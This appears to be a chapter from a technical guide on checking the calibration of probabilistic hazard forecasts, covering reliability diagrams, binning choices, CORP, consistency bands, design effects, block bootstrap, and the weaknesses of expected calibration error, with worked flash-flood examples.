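A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against forecast probability. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points differ from the diagonal only by chance. Chance almost always moves them off it, so an evaluator has to judge whether a gap is due to a fault in the forecasts or to chance. On a hazard map, chance matters more than one would expect from the number of cases, because one storm can determine the outcome in thousands of cells.

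### Binning and counting

A forecaster who uses only a few probabilities, as Ben did with 0.15 and 0.60, gets one point for each. Most models give a different probability in nearly every case, so the evaluator first has to group similar forecasts into bins:

1. Sort the cases into bins by their forecast probability.
2. Average the forecasts in each bin. This gives the point's horizontal position.
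3. Divide the number of events in the bin by the number of cases. This gives its vertical position.
4. Show how many cases each bin contains, usually in a small histogram under the plot.

Some diagrams use the middle of the bin in step 2 instead of the average forecast. *Probability Verification*, a page of online diagrams from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), uses ten bins and plots them at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. This can be badly misleading for a rare hazard. Suppose nearly all the forecasts in the lowest bin are close to 0.5%, and the event happens 0.5% of the time. The forecasts are calibrated, but plotting them at 5% makes them look ten times too high.

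### How the choice of bins changes the picture

Equal-width bins cover probability ranges of the same size, such as 0 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4, while equal-count bins each contain the same number of cases. The difference matters most when forecasts are mostly low, as in this invented record of 400 flash-flood forecasts.

| Forecast | Cases | Floods | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 4 | 0.04 |
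| 0.03 | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.08 | 100 | 6 | 0.06 |
| 0.15 | 60 | 6 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 12 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

Five equal-width bins and four equal-count bins turn the same record into these points:

| Binning | Forecasts in the bin | Cases | Mean forecast | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width | 0.01 to 0.15 | 360 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
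| Equal width | 0.30 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Equal width | 0.50 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal width | 0.70 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Equal width | 0.90 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Equal count | 0.01 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Equal count | 0.03 | 100 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| Equal count | 0.08 | 100 | 0.080 | 0.060 |
| Equal count | 0.15 to 0.90 | 100 | 0.272 | 0.230 |

With equal-width bins, the point for 360 of the 400 cases is exactly on the diagonal, but only because the errors cancel. The forecasts of 1% and 3% were too low, and those of 8% and 15% were too high. Someone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.02 would go unprotected on the 1% days, when floods came 4% of the time. The equal-count bins reveal this problem, but they merge every forecast from 0.15 to 0.90 into one point. For hazards, a sensible compromise is narrow bins at the low end, where there are many cases and most users' ratios lie, and wider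 bins above.

Small changes in the bins can also change the diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from a statistically corrected version of the ECMWF ensemble. Equal-width bins gave drastically different diagrams depending on whether there were 9, 10 or 11 of them, and one diagram had a sharp upward spike. Equal-count bins were often unstable too, typically because many cases shared a forecast value at the edge of a bin.

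Researchers have not agreed on how many bins to use, though they usually pick 10, 15 or 20, as Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) note in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View…*. They propose choosing the number by cross-validation, drawing the diagram from part of the data and testing how well it predicts outcomes in the rest. In an appendix to an early version of their paper, Dimitriadis and colleagues show that any fixed number of bins generally leaves an error that more data cannot remove, because each bin averages over the variation inside it. If every bin holds the same number of cases, the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the total number of cases, so it doubles when there are eight times as many cases.

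### Logarithmic axes for rare events

The base rate in Mesogeos is 1.8 in 10 million, so on ordinary axes from 0 to 1 every calibrated forecast would sit in the bottom left corner. A forecast of 1 in a million would look the same as one of 1 in 10,000. Logarithmic axes solve this by giving each factor of ten the same length. The diagonal still marks calibration, and forecasts that are always twice the observed frequency form a line parallel to it. The bins should have equal widths on the logarithmic scale, so one bin might run from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million.

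A logarithmic axis has no zero, so a bin without any events cannot be plotted as a point. Leaving it out would bias the diagram, because only bins with events would remain. The evaluator can show an upper limit instead. If no event occurs in n independent cases, the true probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 1,000 cases without a flood are compatible with any probability up to about 0.3%. The evaluator also needs to count separately any events that followed forecasts of exactly zero.

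Log-odds axes make an uncorrected base rate easier to spot. If the only fault is that the model was trained on a balanced sample, its odds are too high by a constant factor, so the curve runs parallel to the diagonal.

### Reading the curve

| Shape of the curve | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below the diagonal | Overforecasting | 20% happens 10% of the time, 60% happens 40% |
| Above the diagonal | Underforecasting | 20% happens 30% of the time, 60% happens 80% |
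| Flatter than the diagonal and crossing it | Overconfidence | 10% happens 25% of the time, 80% happens 60% |
| Steeper than the diagonal and crossing it | Underconfidence | 20% happens 10% of the time, 70% happens 85% |
| Nearly horizontal | Lack of resolution | 10% happens 29% of the time, 80% happens 31% |

Overconfident forecasts are too extreme in both directions, and underconfident ones stay too close to the average. A nearly horizontal curve means the event is about equally common whatever the forecast.

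Overprediction and underprediction are easy to confuse. In their study of solar-flare forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues describe two curves below the diagonal as overprediction in the introduction and as underprediction later. Overprediction is correct, because a point below the diagonal means the event happened less often than forecast.

Researchers also use these terms differently. Hamill (2026), in *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created from Hourly Probabilities*, tested a research model that combines six hourly rain forecasts for the United States into one forecast of the six-hour total. The comparison method treated the hours as independent. When it gave a 90% chance of more than 0.25 mm, 12 hours ahead, that much rain fell only about 77% of the time, compared with about 90% for the new model. Hamill calls the comparison method overconfident, but its curve was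 below the diagonal over most of the range, which is overforecasting as defined in the table.

A reliability curve can show a user what forecast probability to act on. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) gives the example of a user who wants to act when the real chance of the event reaches 40%. With the day-ahead AutoFcst forecasts, that user should act at a forecast of around 23%, because the event followed such forecasts about 40% of the time.

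When a record is short, a straight line fitted to the points can vary less by chance than the points themselves. *On the reliability of Seasonal Climate Forecasts* (2013) fits such a line, weighting each point by its number of forecasts. A slope of 1 is ideal, a lower slope indicates overconfidence, and a slope of 0 means no resolution. But a straight line can miss a fault limited to a narrow range of probabilities, such as the one in the 1% forecasts in the flood record.

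### CORP: letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) proposed a method called CORP that avoids the need to choose bins. The name stands for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. CORP assumes only that the true frequency of the event never falls as the forecast rises. Among all curves that satisfy this assumption, it picks the one with the smallest squared distance from the outcomes. This is isotonic regression, which statisticians also use to recalibrate forecasts.

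The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the curve by merging neighbouring groups when the observed frequency falls as the forecast rises. Suppose four groups of equal size, sorted from the lowest forecast to the highest, have observed frequencies of 0.05, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.50. The algorithm merges the second and third groups, which gives them a shared frequency of 0.20.

1. Compare 0.05 with 0.25. The frequency rises, so leave them.
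2. Compare 0.25 with 0.15. The frequency falls, so pool the two groups. Their shared frequency is (0.25 + 0.15)/2 = 0.20.
3. Look back. The pooled 0.20 is above 0.05, so nothing further needs pooling on that side.
4. Compare 0.20 with 0.50. The frequency rises, so stop.

The result is 0.05, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.50. Step 3 matters because pooling can create a new violation. If the first group had a frequency of 0.22, it would exceed the pooled 0.20, and the first three groups would merge at about 0.21. When groups differ in size, the pooled frequency is the total number of events divided by the total number of cases.

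The algorithm can start from single cases, each with a frequency of 0 or 1, instead of groups. For example, if five cases in order of forecast have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1, the algorithm changes their frequencies to 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1. The flat stretches in the final curve are bins determined by the data.

In the flood record, the observed frequencies already rise with the forecast probability up to 0.50. Only the last two groups are out of order, and pooling them gives 6 floods in 8 cases, or 0.75. CORP keeps the detail at the low end that was lost in the equal-width bins and merges only the tiny groups at the top.

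At Niamey, it grouped the ECMWF ensemble's forecasts into a few long flat stretches. Rain followed only 12.5% of the forecasts between 17% and 38%, and 48% of those between 40% and 81%. The ensemble was in operational use, but 92 days at one site are weak evidence about the system as a whole.

In simulations, Dimitriadis and colleagues compared CORP with fixed and equal-count bins for several distributions of forecasts. CORP had the smallest average squared error at every sample size. But it still needs a lot of data, especially when nearly every forecast has a different value. Halving the typical error then takes about eight times as many cases, compared with four times when the forecaster uses only a few values.

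Assuming a rising curve is usually reasonable. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that practitioners routinely dismiss falling sections as artefacts, but a fall can be real. For example, a fire model might give its highest probabilities to deserts, where the weather is extreme but there is little to burn. CORP would turn that fall into a flat stretch, so a binned diagram is useful as well. The ends of the curve also need care. CORP assigns a frequency of 0 to every forecast below the lowest forecast that preceded an event, and when events are rare, these forecasts can make up much of the record.

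### Consistency bands and confidence bands

A consistency band shows how far the points would stray from the diagonal by chance if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced the idea for binned diagrams, and the CORP paper extended it. In its simplest form, the simulation works as follows:

1. Keep the forecasts and discard the real outcomes.
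2. For each case, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and record an event if it is below the forecast probability. The forecasts are now calibrated by construction.
3. Draw the reliability diagram for these artificial outcomes, with the same method as for the real ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times.
5. At each forecast value, find the range that contains the middle 90% of the simulated frequencies.

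For the 100 flood forecasts of 1%, the middle 90% of simulations have between 0 and 3 floods. Four or more occur in only about 2% of simulations, so the 4 observed floods are evidence that these forecasts were too low. The three forecasts of 90% look worse on the diagram because only two floods followed, but calibrated forecasts would be followed by two or fewer floods 27% of the time.

A band of this kind applies to one point at a time. If eight separate points each have a 90% chance of falling inside their bands, there is a 57% chance that at least one will fall outside, even if every forecast is calibrated. One point outside its band among eight is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, unless it is far outside or the evaluator had a reason to look there before seeing the data.

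A confidence band surrounds the observed curve instead of the diagonal and shows which true frequencies are compatible with the outcomes. For the 1% flood forecasts, a 90% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 8.9%. It leads to the same conclusion as the consistency band but also shows how large the error might be.

Points inside a consistency band do not prove that forecasts are calibrated, because with few cases the band is so wide that even poorly calibrated forecasts can fall inside it. Showing that forecasts are calibrated well enough requires a confidence band that stays close to the diagonal. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) presents confidence bands for this purpose. The bands' guarantee holds for any sample size and assumes only that the true calibration curve rises.

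Forecasters can also test calibration without drawing a curve. *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* (Bröcker, 2020) uses cumulative deviations, running totals of the differences between outcomes and forecasts. If the forecasts are calibrated, the total should fluctuate around zero. This method avoids bins, but a running total is harder to read than a reliability diagram.

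### Why 40,000 cases can be worth 1,900

The simulation above draws each outcome independently, but real outcomes on a map are related because neighbouring cells and successive days share the same weather. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that their bands assume independent, or at least interchangeable, cases. When that assumption fails, the bands are usually too narrow, and calibrated forecasts can look miscalibrated.

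Suppose a check covers 400 cells on each of 100 days, or 40,000 cases. Take the difference between outcome and forecast in each cell, and let ρ be the correlation between these differences for two cells on the same day. The variance of a day's total has one contribution from each cell and one from each pair of cells. For m cells, it is larger than it would be for independent cells by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

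design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 399 × 0.05 = 20.95. Dividing 40,000 by 20.95 gives about 1,900 effective cases. If the event happens 10% of the time, the margin of error on its frequency is 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for 40,000 independent cases.

A finer map barely increases the effective number of cases. With 4,000 cells a day and the same correlation, there would be 400,000 cases but only about 1,990 effective ones, because each day can count as at most 1/ρ = 20 independent cases. But doubling the number of days doubles the effective number.

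Even a tiny correlation matters on a large grid. Mariya (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*, studied temperature forecasts from a small research model, each with an interval meant to contain the real temperature 90% of the time. If errors in different cells were unrelated, the global grid would have counted as about 1,660 independent cells. For one standard type of interval, it counted as 432 for forecasts one day ahead and 256 for forecasts ten days ahead. By the formula above, this corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.002 to 0.003 between pairs of cells.

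Errors also persisted over time in that study. When an interval missed the real temperature in a cell, the next day's interval also missed 20% of the time for forecasts one day ahead and 44% of the time for forecasts ten days ahead. When Mariya shuffled the order of the days, both figures fell to about 11%.

Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, measured the effect of ignoring such persistence. They simulated perfectly calibrated forecasts of a quantity such as wind power, with errors that persisted from one time step to the next. Consistency bars calculated as if the errors were independent should have contained the observed frequencies 90% of the time, but did so only 45% to 67% of the time. Bars calculated from artificial series with the persistence estimated from the original series did so 83% to 91%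 of the time.

Pinson and colleagues suggest that the problem may be smaller for yes-or-no events, since the cases in one bin can be far apart in the record. That is plausible for forecasts at a single site, but on a hazard map hundreds of neighbouring cells can fall into the same bin on the same day.

An evaluator can estimate the design effect from the record. For each day, the evaluator subtracts the sum of the forecast probabilities from the number of events. The estimate is the variance of these daily differences divided by the average daily sum of p(1 − p), where p is the forecast in each cell. It would be about 1 for calibrated forecasts with independent cells. It accounts only for dependence within a day, so persistence from day to day needs a further allowance.

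### The block bootstrap

The block bootstrap produces a confidence band without a formula for the dependence. It resamples whole stretches of the record, so cases that share weather stay together:

1. Divide the record into blocks, such as single days or months, with every cell included in each.
2. Draw blocks at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new record is as long as the original. Some blocks will appear several times and others not at all.
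3. Draw the reliability diagram for the new record.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times, and take the middle 90% of the frequencies at each forecast value.

Hamill resampled 228 days, treating each day as a block, repeated this 2,000 times and drew a band covering the middle 80% of the results. For forecasts of more than 10 mm of rain two days ahead, the bin at 90% had about 59,000 cases, but its band stretched from about 90% to 96%. If the cases had been independent, the band would have been about 0.3 points wide. By a rough calculation from those widths, the 59,000 cases held about as much information as 120 independent ones. In the bins from 40% to 80%, the observed frequencies were 4 to 8 points above the forecasts and the bands excluded the diagonal, so the model really was underforecasting there.

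Blocks have to be long enough to contain most of the dependence, but very long blocks leave too few to resample. Single-day blocks keep a storm's cells together but split a storm that lasts three days. For US rainfall extremes from 1950 to 2017, *A probabilistic gridded product for daily precipitation extremes over the United States* (2018) resampled whole years, using the same years for every station. Mariya used 30-day blocks and repeated the analysis with 10 and 60 days. In one comparison of two methods, the lower end of the interval for their difference was 0.43 with 10-day blocks, 0.19 with 30-day blocks and 0.06 with 60-day blocks, so a difference that looked clear with the shortest blocks was barely distinguishable from zero with the longest. It is best to try several lengths and use one beyond which the band stops widening.

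The bootstrap can only resample cases already in the record. In Hamill's two-day forecasts of more than 10 mm, all 276 cases in the 100% bin came true. Every resampled record that contained any of these cases therefore gave a frequency of 100%, and the band had no width. Even if the 276 cases were independent, the true frequency could be as low as 99%, and if they came from a handful of storms, it could be much lower. The same problem affects bins with no events and any record in which one or two disasters supply most of the events.

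### How many events a check needs

For rare events, the precision of a check depends on the number of events much more than on the number of cases. If events are independent, a count that should average E typically varies by about √E. Suppose the true frequency is r times the forecast. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a test at the usual 5% level, a bin needs enough cases for the forecasts to add up to about

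E = (1.96 + 0.84√r)² / (r − 1)²

events. The table gives some examples, which are slightly optimistic where the numbers are smallest.

| True frequency divided by forecast | Events forecast | Events that actually happen, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 184 | 147 |
| 1.2 | 207 | 249 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 54 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |

The number of cases needed is the expected number of events divided by the forecast probability. When the forecast is 1%, detecting a true frequency of 2% takes about 1,000 independent cases, and detecting 1.2% takes about 21,000. If the cases are not independent, the number needed is the independent number multiplied by the design effect.

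Even a large record such as Mesogeos can have too few fires to check each bin of a reliability diagram closely. Mesogeos averages about 500 large fires a year, so its two test years would contain about 1,000. If the design effect were 5, these would be equivalent to 200 independent fires, enough to detect forecasts that are a quarter too high or too low on average. If they were split evenly among ten bins, each bin would have the equivalent of 20 independent fires, just enough to detect a forecast that is half the true frequency but not one that is two-thirds of it.

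## Expected calibration error and other single-number measures

Researchers comparing many models usually want one number for each instead of a page of reliability diagrams. The most common choice is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between forecast probability and observed frequency. ECE is easy to calculate and explain, but a low value does not show that hazard probabilities are right, and a high one can come from chance or the choice of bins.

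### Calculating ECE

Sort N cases into bins by forecast probability. For each bin, let n be the number of cases, p the average forecast and o the observed frequency. Then

ECE = Σ n|p − o| / N

The vertical bars make every gap positive, whether the forecasts were too high or too low. In each bin, *np* is the number of events forecast and *no* is the number that happened, so ECE is also the sum of the absolute differences between these counts, divided by *N*. The table shows this calculation for the earlier record of 400 flash-flood forecasts, using five bins of equal width.

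| Forecasts in the bin | Cases | Floods forecast | Floods observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.15 | 360 | 21.0 | 21 | 0.0 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 6.0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 12 | 6.0 | 6 | 0.0 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 2.7 | 2 | 0.7 |

The differences add up to 2.2, so the ECE is 2.2/400 = 0.0055, or about half a percentage point. Some researchers square the gaps instead, which gives the reliability term of the Brier score.

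### Chance pushes ECE upwards

Sampling noise gives even a perfectly calibrated forecaster a positive ECE. Suppose each bin holds 100 perfectly calibrated 30% forecasts. The observed frequency in a bin has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or 0.046, and its average distance from 0.30 is about 0.8 times that, or 0.037. ECE averages the absolute gaps, so gaps in opposite directions do not cancel, and the forecaster's ECE will be close to 0.037 however many such bins there are. Reducing it to 0.0037 takes 10,000 forecasts per bin.

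*Random Forest Calibration* (2025) reports that, with little data, this effect can give a perfectly calibrated model a higher calibration error than a mediocre one.

The simplest remedy is to work out what chance alone would produce. The simulation behind a consistency band creates artificial outcomes that match the forecasts, and the evaluator can calculate the ECE of each artificial record as well as its diagram. Another remedy is to subtract an estimate of the chance effect. For the squared version, the corrected value in each bin is

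(p − o)² − o(1 − o)/(n − 1)

Kängsepp and colleagues used a correction of this kind in their experiments. In the flood record, with a separate bin for each of the eight forecast values, the squared error is 0.0015 and the correction is 0.0031, so the corrected value is −0.0016. A true squared error cannot be negative, so this means only that the gaps are no larger than chance would produce. But a total over all the bins can hide a fault in the most important one. The corrected value for the 1% forecasts alone is positive, at 0.0005, and four times as many floods followed those forecasts as predicted.

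Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, propose an estimate, rankECE, that needs neither bins nor a separate correction. They sort the cases by forecast, multiply each case's error (outcome minus forecast) by the next case's error, add up the products and divide by the number of cases. Neighbours in the sorted list have almost the same forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated and the outcomes independent, the products average about zero. If forecasts of 0.3 are never followed by the event, every error is −0.3 and every product is 0.09, the squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared ECE. On a hazard map, however, neighbours in the list will often be neighbouring cells under the same storm. Their errors then share a sign even when the forecasts are calibrated, and the estimate can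 be too high.

No method can estimate the true ECE accurately in every situation. Suppose a model gives a slightly different probability near 0.5 in every case, and half the events happen. The squared ECE is almost zero if each case is a coin toss, but 0.25 if the last digits of the forecast determine the outcome. No sample can distinguish these two possibilities, because no forecast value recurs. Chatterjee and Barber give a formal version of this result, in which the worst-case error for forecasts near 0.5 is at least 0.125 whatever the sample size. The second possibility is far-fetched for a real model. If the gap between forecast and frequency changes gradually with the forecast, rankECE approaches the true value quickly as the record grows.

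### The bins change the answer

The difference in the lowest of the five flood bins is zero only because opposite errors cancel. Other bins give quite different values. The last column shows the average ECE that perfectly calibrated forecasts would have if the cases were independent.

| Binning | ECE | Average from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Five of equal width | 0.0055 | 0.019 |
| Four of equal count | 0.0280 | 0.019 |
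| One for each of the eight forecast values | 0.0305 | 0.027 |

The largest ECE is more than five times the smallest, even though the forecasts and floods are the same. Using fewer bins reduces chance variation but lets more errors cancel. Two models can therefore be compared fairly only on the same cases and with the same binning rule, and even then the result may depend on the rule.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, compared many versions of one small image-classification network, trained on different subsets of a standard image collection. When they increased the number of bins from 5 to 2,000, the relationship between the usual calibration error and the quality of the predictions reversed. With their own measure, which squares the total error in each bin and checks every class separately, the trend stayed the same.

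### Rare events leave almost nothing to measure

If an event has a base rate of 0.001, a forecaster who always says zero has an ECE of 0.001, and so does one who always says 0.002, twice the true rate. A forecaster who always says 0.01, ten times the true rate, has an ECE of 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points. That would look excellent beside the 4 to 10 percentage points that Guo and colleagues found typical of neural networks for images and text, but a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.005 who relied on this forecast would buy protection every day, even though it was never worthwhile.

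ECE measures the gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies in percentage points, and these gaps are usually small when the event is rare. In Mesogeos, forecasting zero everywhere on the full map would give an ECE equal to the base rate, 0.00000018. An ECE for a rare hazard therefore means little unless the base rate is reported with it.

Calculating ECE separately for cases with and without the event does not solve the problem, because it measures how far apart the forecasts for the two groups are, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration. *EVEREST* (2026), which describes a research model for rare solar flares, reports an ECE of 0.0097 for 71,625 periods without a flare and 0.4236 for 104 periods with one, and calls the first result excellent. But in a group that contains only flares, the observed frequency is 1 in every bin, so a forecaster can reach an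 ECE of zero only by forecasting a probability of 1 every time.

The two figures allow a more useful check. If both are probabilities of a flare, the average forecast was 0.0097 for periods without a flare and 0.576 for periods with one. The average over all periods would then be about 1.05%, roughly seven times the 0.145% of periods in which flares occurred.

### A constant forecast can win

Ada, who forecast the base rate every day, and Cora, who separated the riskier days from the safer ones, both have an ECE of zero. This is expected, because ECE does not measure discrimination. The more serious problem is that a constant forecast can have a lower ECE than a better forecast.

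Replacing every forecast in a record with the average forecast can never raise the ECE, because it merges all the bins into one, where errors in opposite directions cancel. The 400 flood forecasts average 0.098, which implies 39.2 floods in total, and 38 were observed. Forecasting 0.098 every time would therefore give an ECE of 1.2/400 = 0.003, lower than the ECE of the real forecasts under any of the three binnings. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove the same for the other calibration measures then known.

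They illustrate the effect with events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. With 10,000 cases in 100 bins of equal count, a forecaster who gives the true probability for every case gets an ECE of about 0.039, all of it from chance. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets about 0.004, so anyone choosing by ECE alone would pick the second forecaster.

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes how someone who forecasts day by day can also offset earlier errors with dishonest later forecasts. Suppose rain is a coin toss on each of the first 100 days, certain not to fall on the next 100, and certain to fall on the last 100. An honest forecaster says 0.5, then 0, then 1. If it rains on 54 of the first 100 days, the honest ECE is 4/300, or 0.013. A dishonest forecaster says 0.5 on eight of the days that are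 certain to be dry. It then rains on exactly half of the days with a 0.5 forecast (54 of 108), and the ECE falls to zero. The Brier score penalizes those eight forecasts, which raise it by 0.007.

A calibration measure is truthful if forecasters expect the lowest error when they state what they believe, as with a proper score. Hartline and colleagues found one for cases that are judged together:

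1. Pick a threshold at random between 0 and 1, and split the forecasts into those below it and the rest.
2. In each group, subtract the number of events from the sum of the forecasts, and square the result.
3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of cases.
4. Average over all possible thresholds.

Because step 2 squares each group's total without dividing by the group's size, the expected result for honest forecasts of independent events is the same however the cases are grouped. A forecaster therefore gains nothing by changing the groups.

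This measure has two weaknesses for hazards. The first is that only 1% of the thresholds lie below 0.01, where most of the forecasts may be. An evaluator could draw the thresholds on a logarithmic scale instead, because the proof of truthfulness works for any rule for drawing them. The second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that the proof requires independent outcomes, and outcomes in cells under the same storm are not independent.

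Gokul and colleagues prove that when forecasts are issued one after another, as public forecasts are, no measure can be perfectly truthful and also separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters in long records. They also construct measures for which the possible gain from misreporting shrinks almost exponentially as the record grows. An agency worried about gaming can judge its forecasters by the Brier score and use calibration measures to diagnose faults.

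### Top-label ECE can hide a bias

Machine-learning software often calculates a different quantity that is also called expected calibration error (ECE). According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the standard ECE for problems with several classes uses only the class with the highest predicted probability. For a hazard forecast, that class is either "event" or "no event", and this top-label ECE compares its predicted probability with how often the prediction is correct.

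Suppose half the forecasts are 0.2 and half are 0.8, and the event happens 10% of the time in the first group and 70% of the time in the second. Both groups overstate the risk by 10 percentage points, so the ECE for the event is 0.10. The likelier class has a confidence of 0.8 in both groups, but it is "no event" in the first, which is right 90% of the time, and "event" in the second, which is right 70% of the time. Both groups therefore land in the same bin, where the likelier class is right 80% of the time overall. This matches the confidence of 0.8, so the top-label ECE is zero.

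The cancellation can occur only when forecasts fall on both sides of 0.5. If every forecast is below 0.5, the more likely class is always "no event" and, with matching bins, the two kinds of ECE are equal. Fire models tested on balanced samples usually produce many forecasts on both sides of 0.5, so top-label ECE is most misleading in the tests that researchers run most often. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that for yes-or-no problems the usual calculation uses the probability of the event itself. Practice varies, so a paper needs to state which version it used.

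### The CORP split of the Brier score

CORP, the method of drawing a reliability diagram without choosing bins, also gives a way to split the Brier score. Let S be the Brier score of the forecasts, C the score after isotonic regression has replaced them with the frequencies on the CORP curve, and R the score of always stating the base rate. Then

- miscalibration = S − C
- discrimination = R − C
- uncertainty = R

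and S = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty. Miscalibration is thus the improvement that the best rising correction would have brought, chosen with hindsight. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative and that the split is exact, whereas Murphy's original split is exact only if all the forecasts in a group are the same.

They applied it to four sets of rain forecasts for Niamey. The uncertainty was 0.244 for all of them.

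| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble, in operational use | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Reference forecast from past climate | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Statistical forecast from data alone | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

The ensemble had the second-best discrimination but scored worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, because its miscalibration was larger than its discrimination. An ECE would have shown the miscalibration but not the good discrimination. The statistical correction removed most of the miscalibration but also some of the discrimination.

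The CORP split has no bins to choose, but chance still inflates its miscalibration term, because the same outcomes are used to fit the curve and to measure miscalibration. Kängsepp and colleagues point out that ordinary ECE has the same problem, since calculating it amounts to fitting a simple curve to the test data. An evaluator should therefore simulate the value that chance alone would produce for either measure.

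### Slope, intercept and the forecast-to-observed ratio

ECE gives the size of an error but not its direction. Two numbers from a logistic regression supply it. The regression fits

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the forecast

where log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Calibrated forecasts have an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 that they are too cautious. When the slope is 1, a negative intercept means that the forecasts are too high, and e^a is the factor that would correct their odds.

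The forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 that had a top-label ECE of zero have a slope of 1.10 and an intercept of −0.67, so the forecast odds are about twice what they should be. If a model's only error is a wrong base rate, the slope is 1 and all of the error appears in the intercept. In Mesogeos, where the prior-shift correction divides the odds by about 2.8 million, the intercept would be about −15.

In the flood record, the slope is 0.75, with a margin of error of about 0.25, which is borderline evidence that the forecasts are too extreme, mostly because the lowest ones are too low. The corrected squared error showed no sign of a problem in the same record. A regression with two parameters can detect miscalibration that changes steadily with the forecast, even when a sum over eight noisy bins misses it, but it can also miss other kinds of miscalibration. The regression cannot use forecasts of exactly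 0 or 1, because their log-odds are infinite.

The forecast-to-observed ratio is simpler still:

ratio = sum of the forecast probabilities / number of events

A ratio above 1 means that the forecast probabilities are too high on average. For rare hazards, the ratio is the most informative single number about the general level of the forecasts. The three forecasters for the event with a base rate of 0.001 had ECEs of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.009, but their ratios were 0, 2 and 10. Because overestimates and underestimates cancel, it is best to calculate the ratio for separate ranges of the forecast as well as overall. The flood forecasts have a ratio of 1.03 overall but 0.25 at a forecast of 1%. Both the overall and the separate ratios need a margin of error, which depends mainly on the number of events.

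### Smooth, distance-based and cutoff measures

A tiny change in the forecasts can cause a jump in ECE. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with an event that happens 75% of the time. A forecaster who always says 0.75 is calibrated and has an ECE of 0. If the forecaster instead says 0.749 whenever the event is going to happen and 0.751 whenever it is not, and each value has its own bin, the ECE jumps to 0.376.

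Two related measures avoid such jumps. Distance from calibration is the smallest average change that would turn the forecasts into calibrated ones, which is at most 0.001 here. Smooth calibration error is the largest value of

average of w(p) × (y − p)

where y is the outcome and w is any weighting between −1 and 1 that changes no faster than the forecast does. It looks for a range of forecasts with a consistent error, but no range can have sharp edges. Evaluators can estimate both measures reliably from ordinary samples.

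Because of that stability, the distance from calibration can be almost zero even when every decision based on the forecasts is wrong. Someone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.75 who follows the altered forecasts will pay for protection on exactly the days without the event and go unprotected on all the others. ECE, by contrast, limits the loss from such decisions. Rossellini and colleagues show that, for any cost-loss ratio, a user who takes the forecasts at face value loses at most the true ECE compared with the best possible use of them. In the cost-loss model, the extra expense is therefore at most ECE × L per case. Ben's ECE is 0.14, so with a loss of $8,000 the bound is $1,120 a day. The builder's actual extra expense from following Ben instead of Cora was $480 a day.

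Rossellini and colleagues propose a compromise called cutoff calibration error. It is the largest difference, in either direction, between the number of events forecast and the number that happened within any range of forecasts, divided by the total number of cases. In the flood record, the worst range runs from 8% to 90%, where the forecasts added up to 35.2 floods and 29 happened, so the cutoff error is 6.2/400 = 0.0155. An evaluator can estimate it without choosing bins. If a user acts whenever the forecast is above some threshold, as people do with hazard warnings, the user's loss is at most twice the cutoff error, in the same units.

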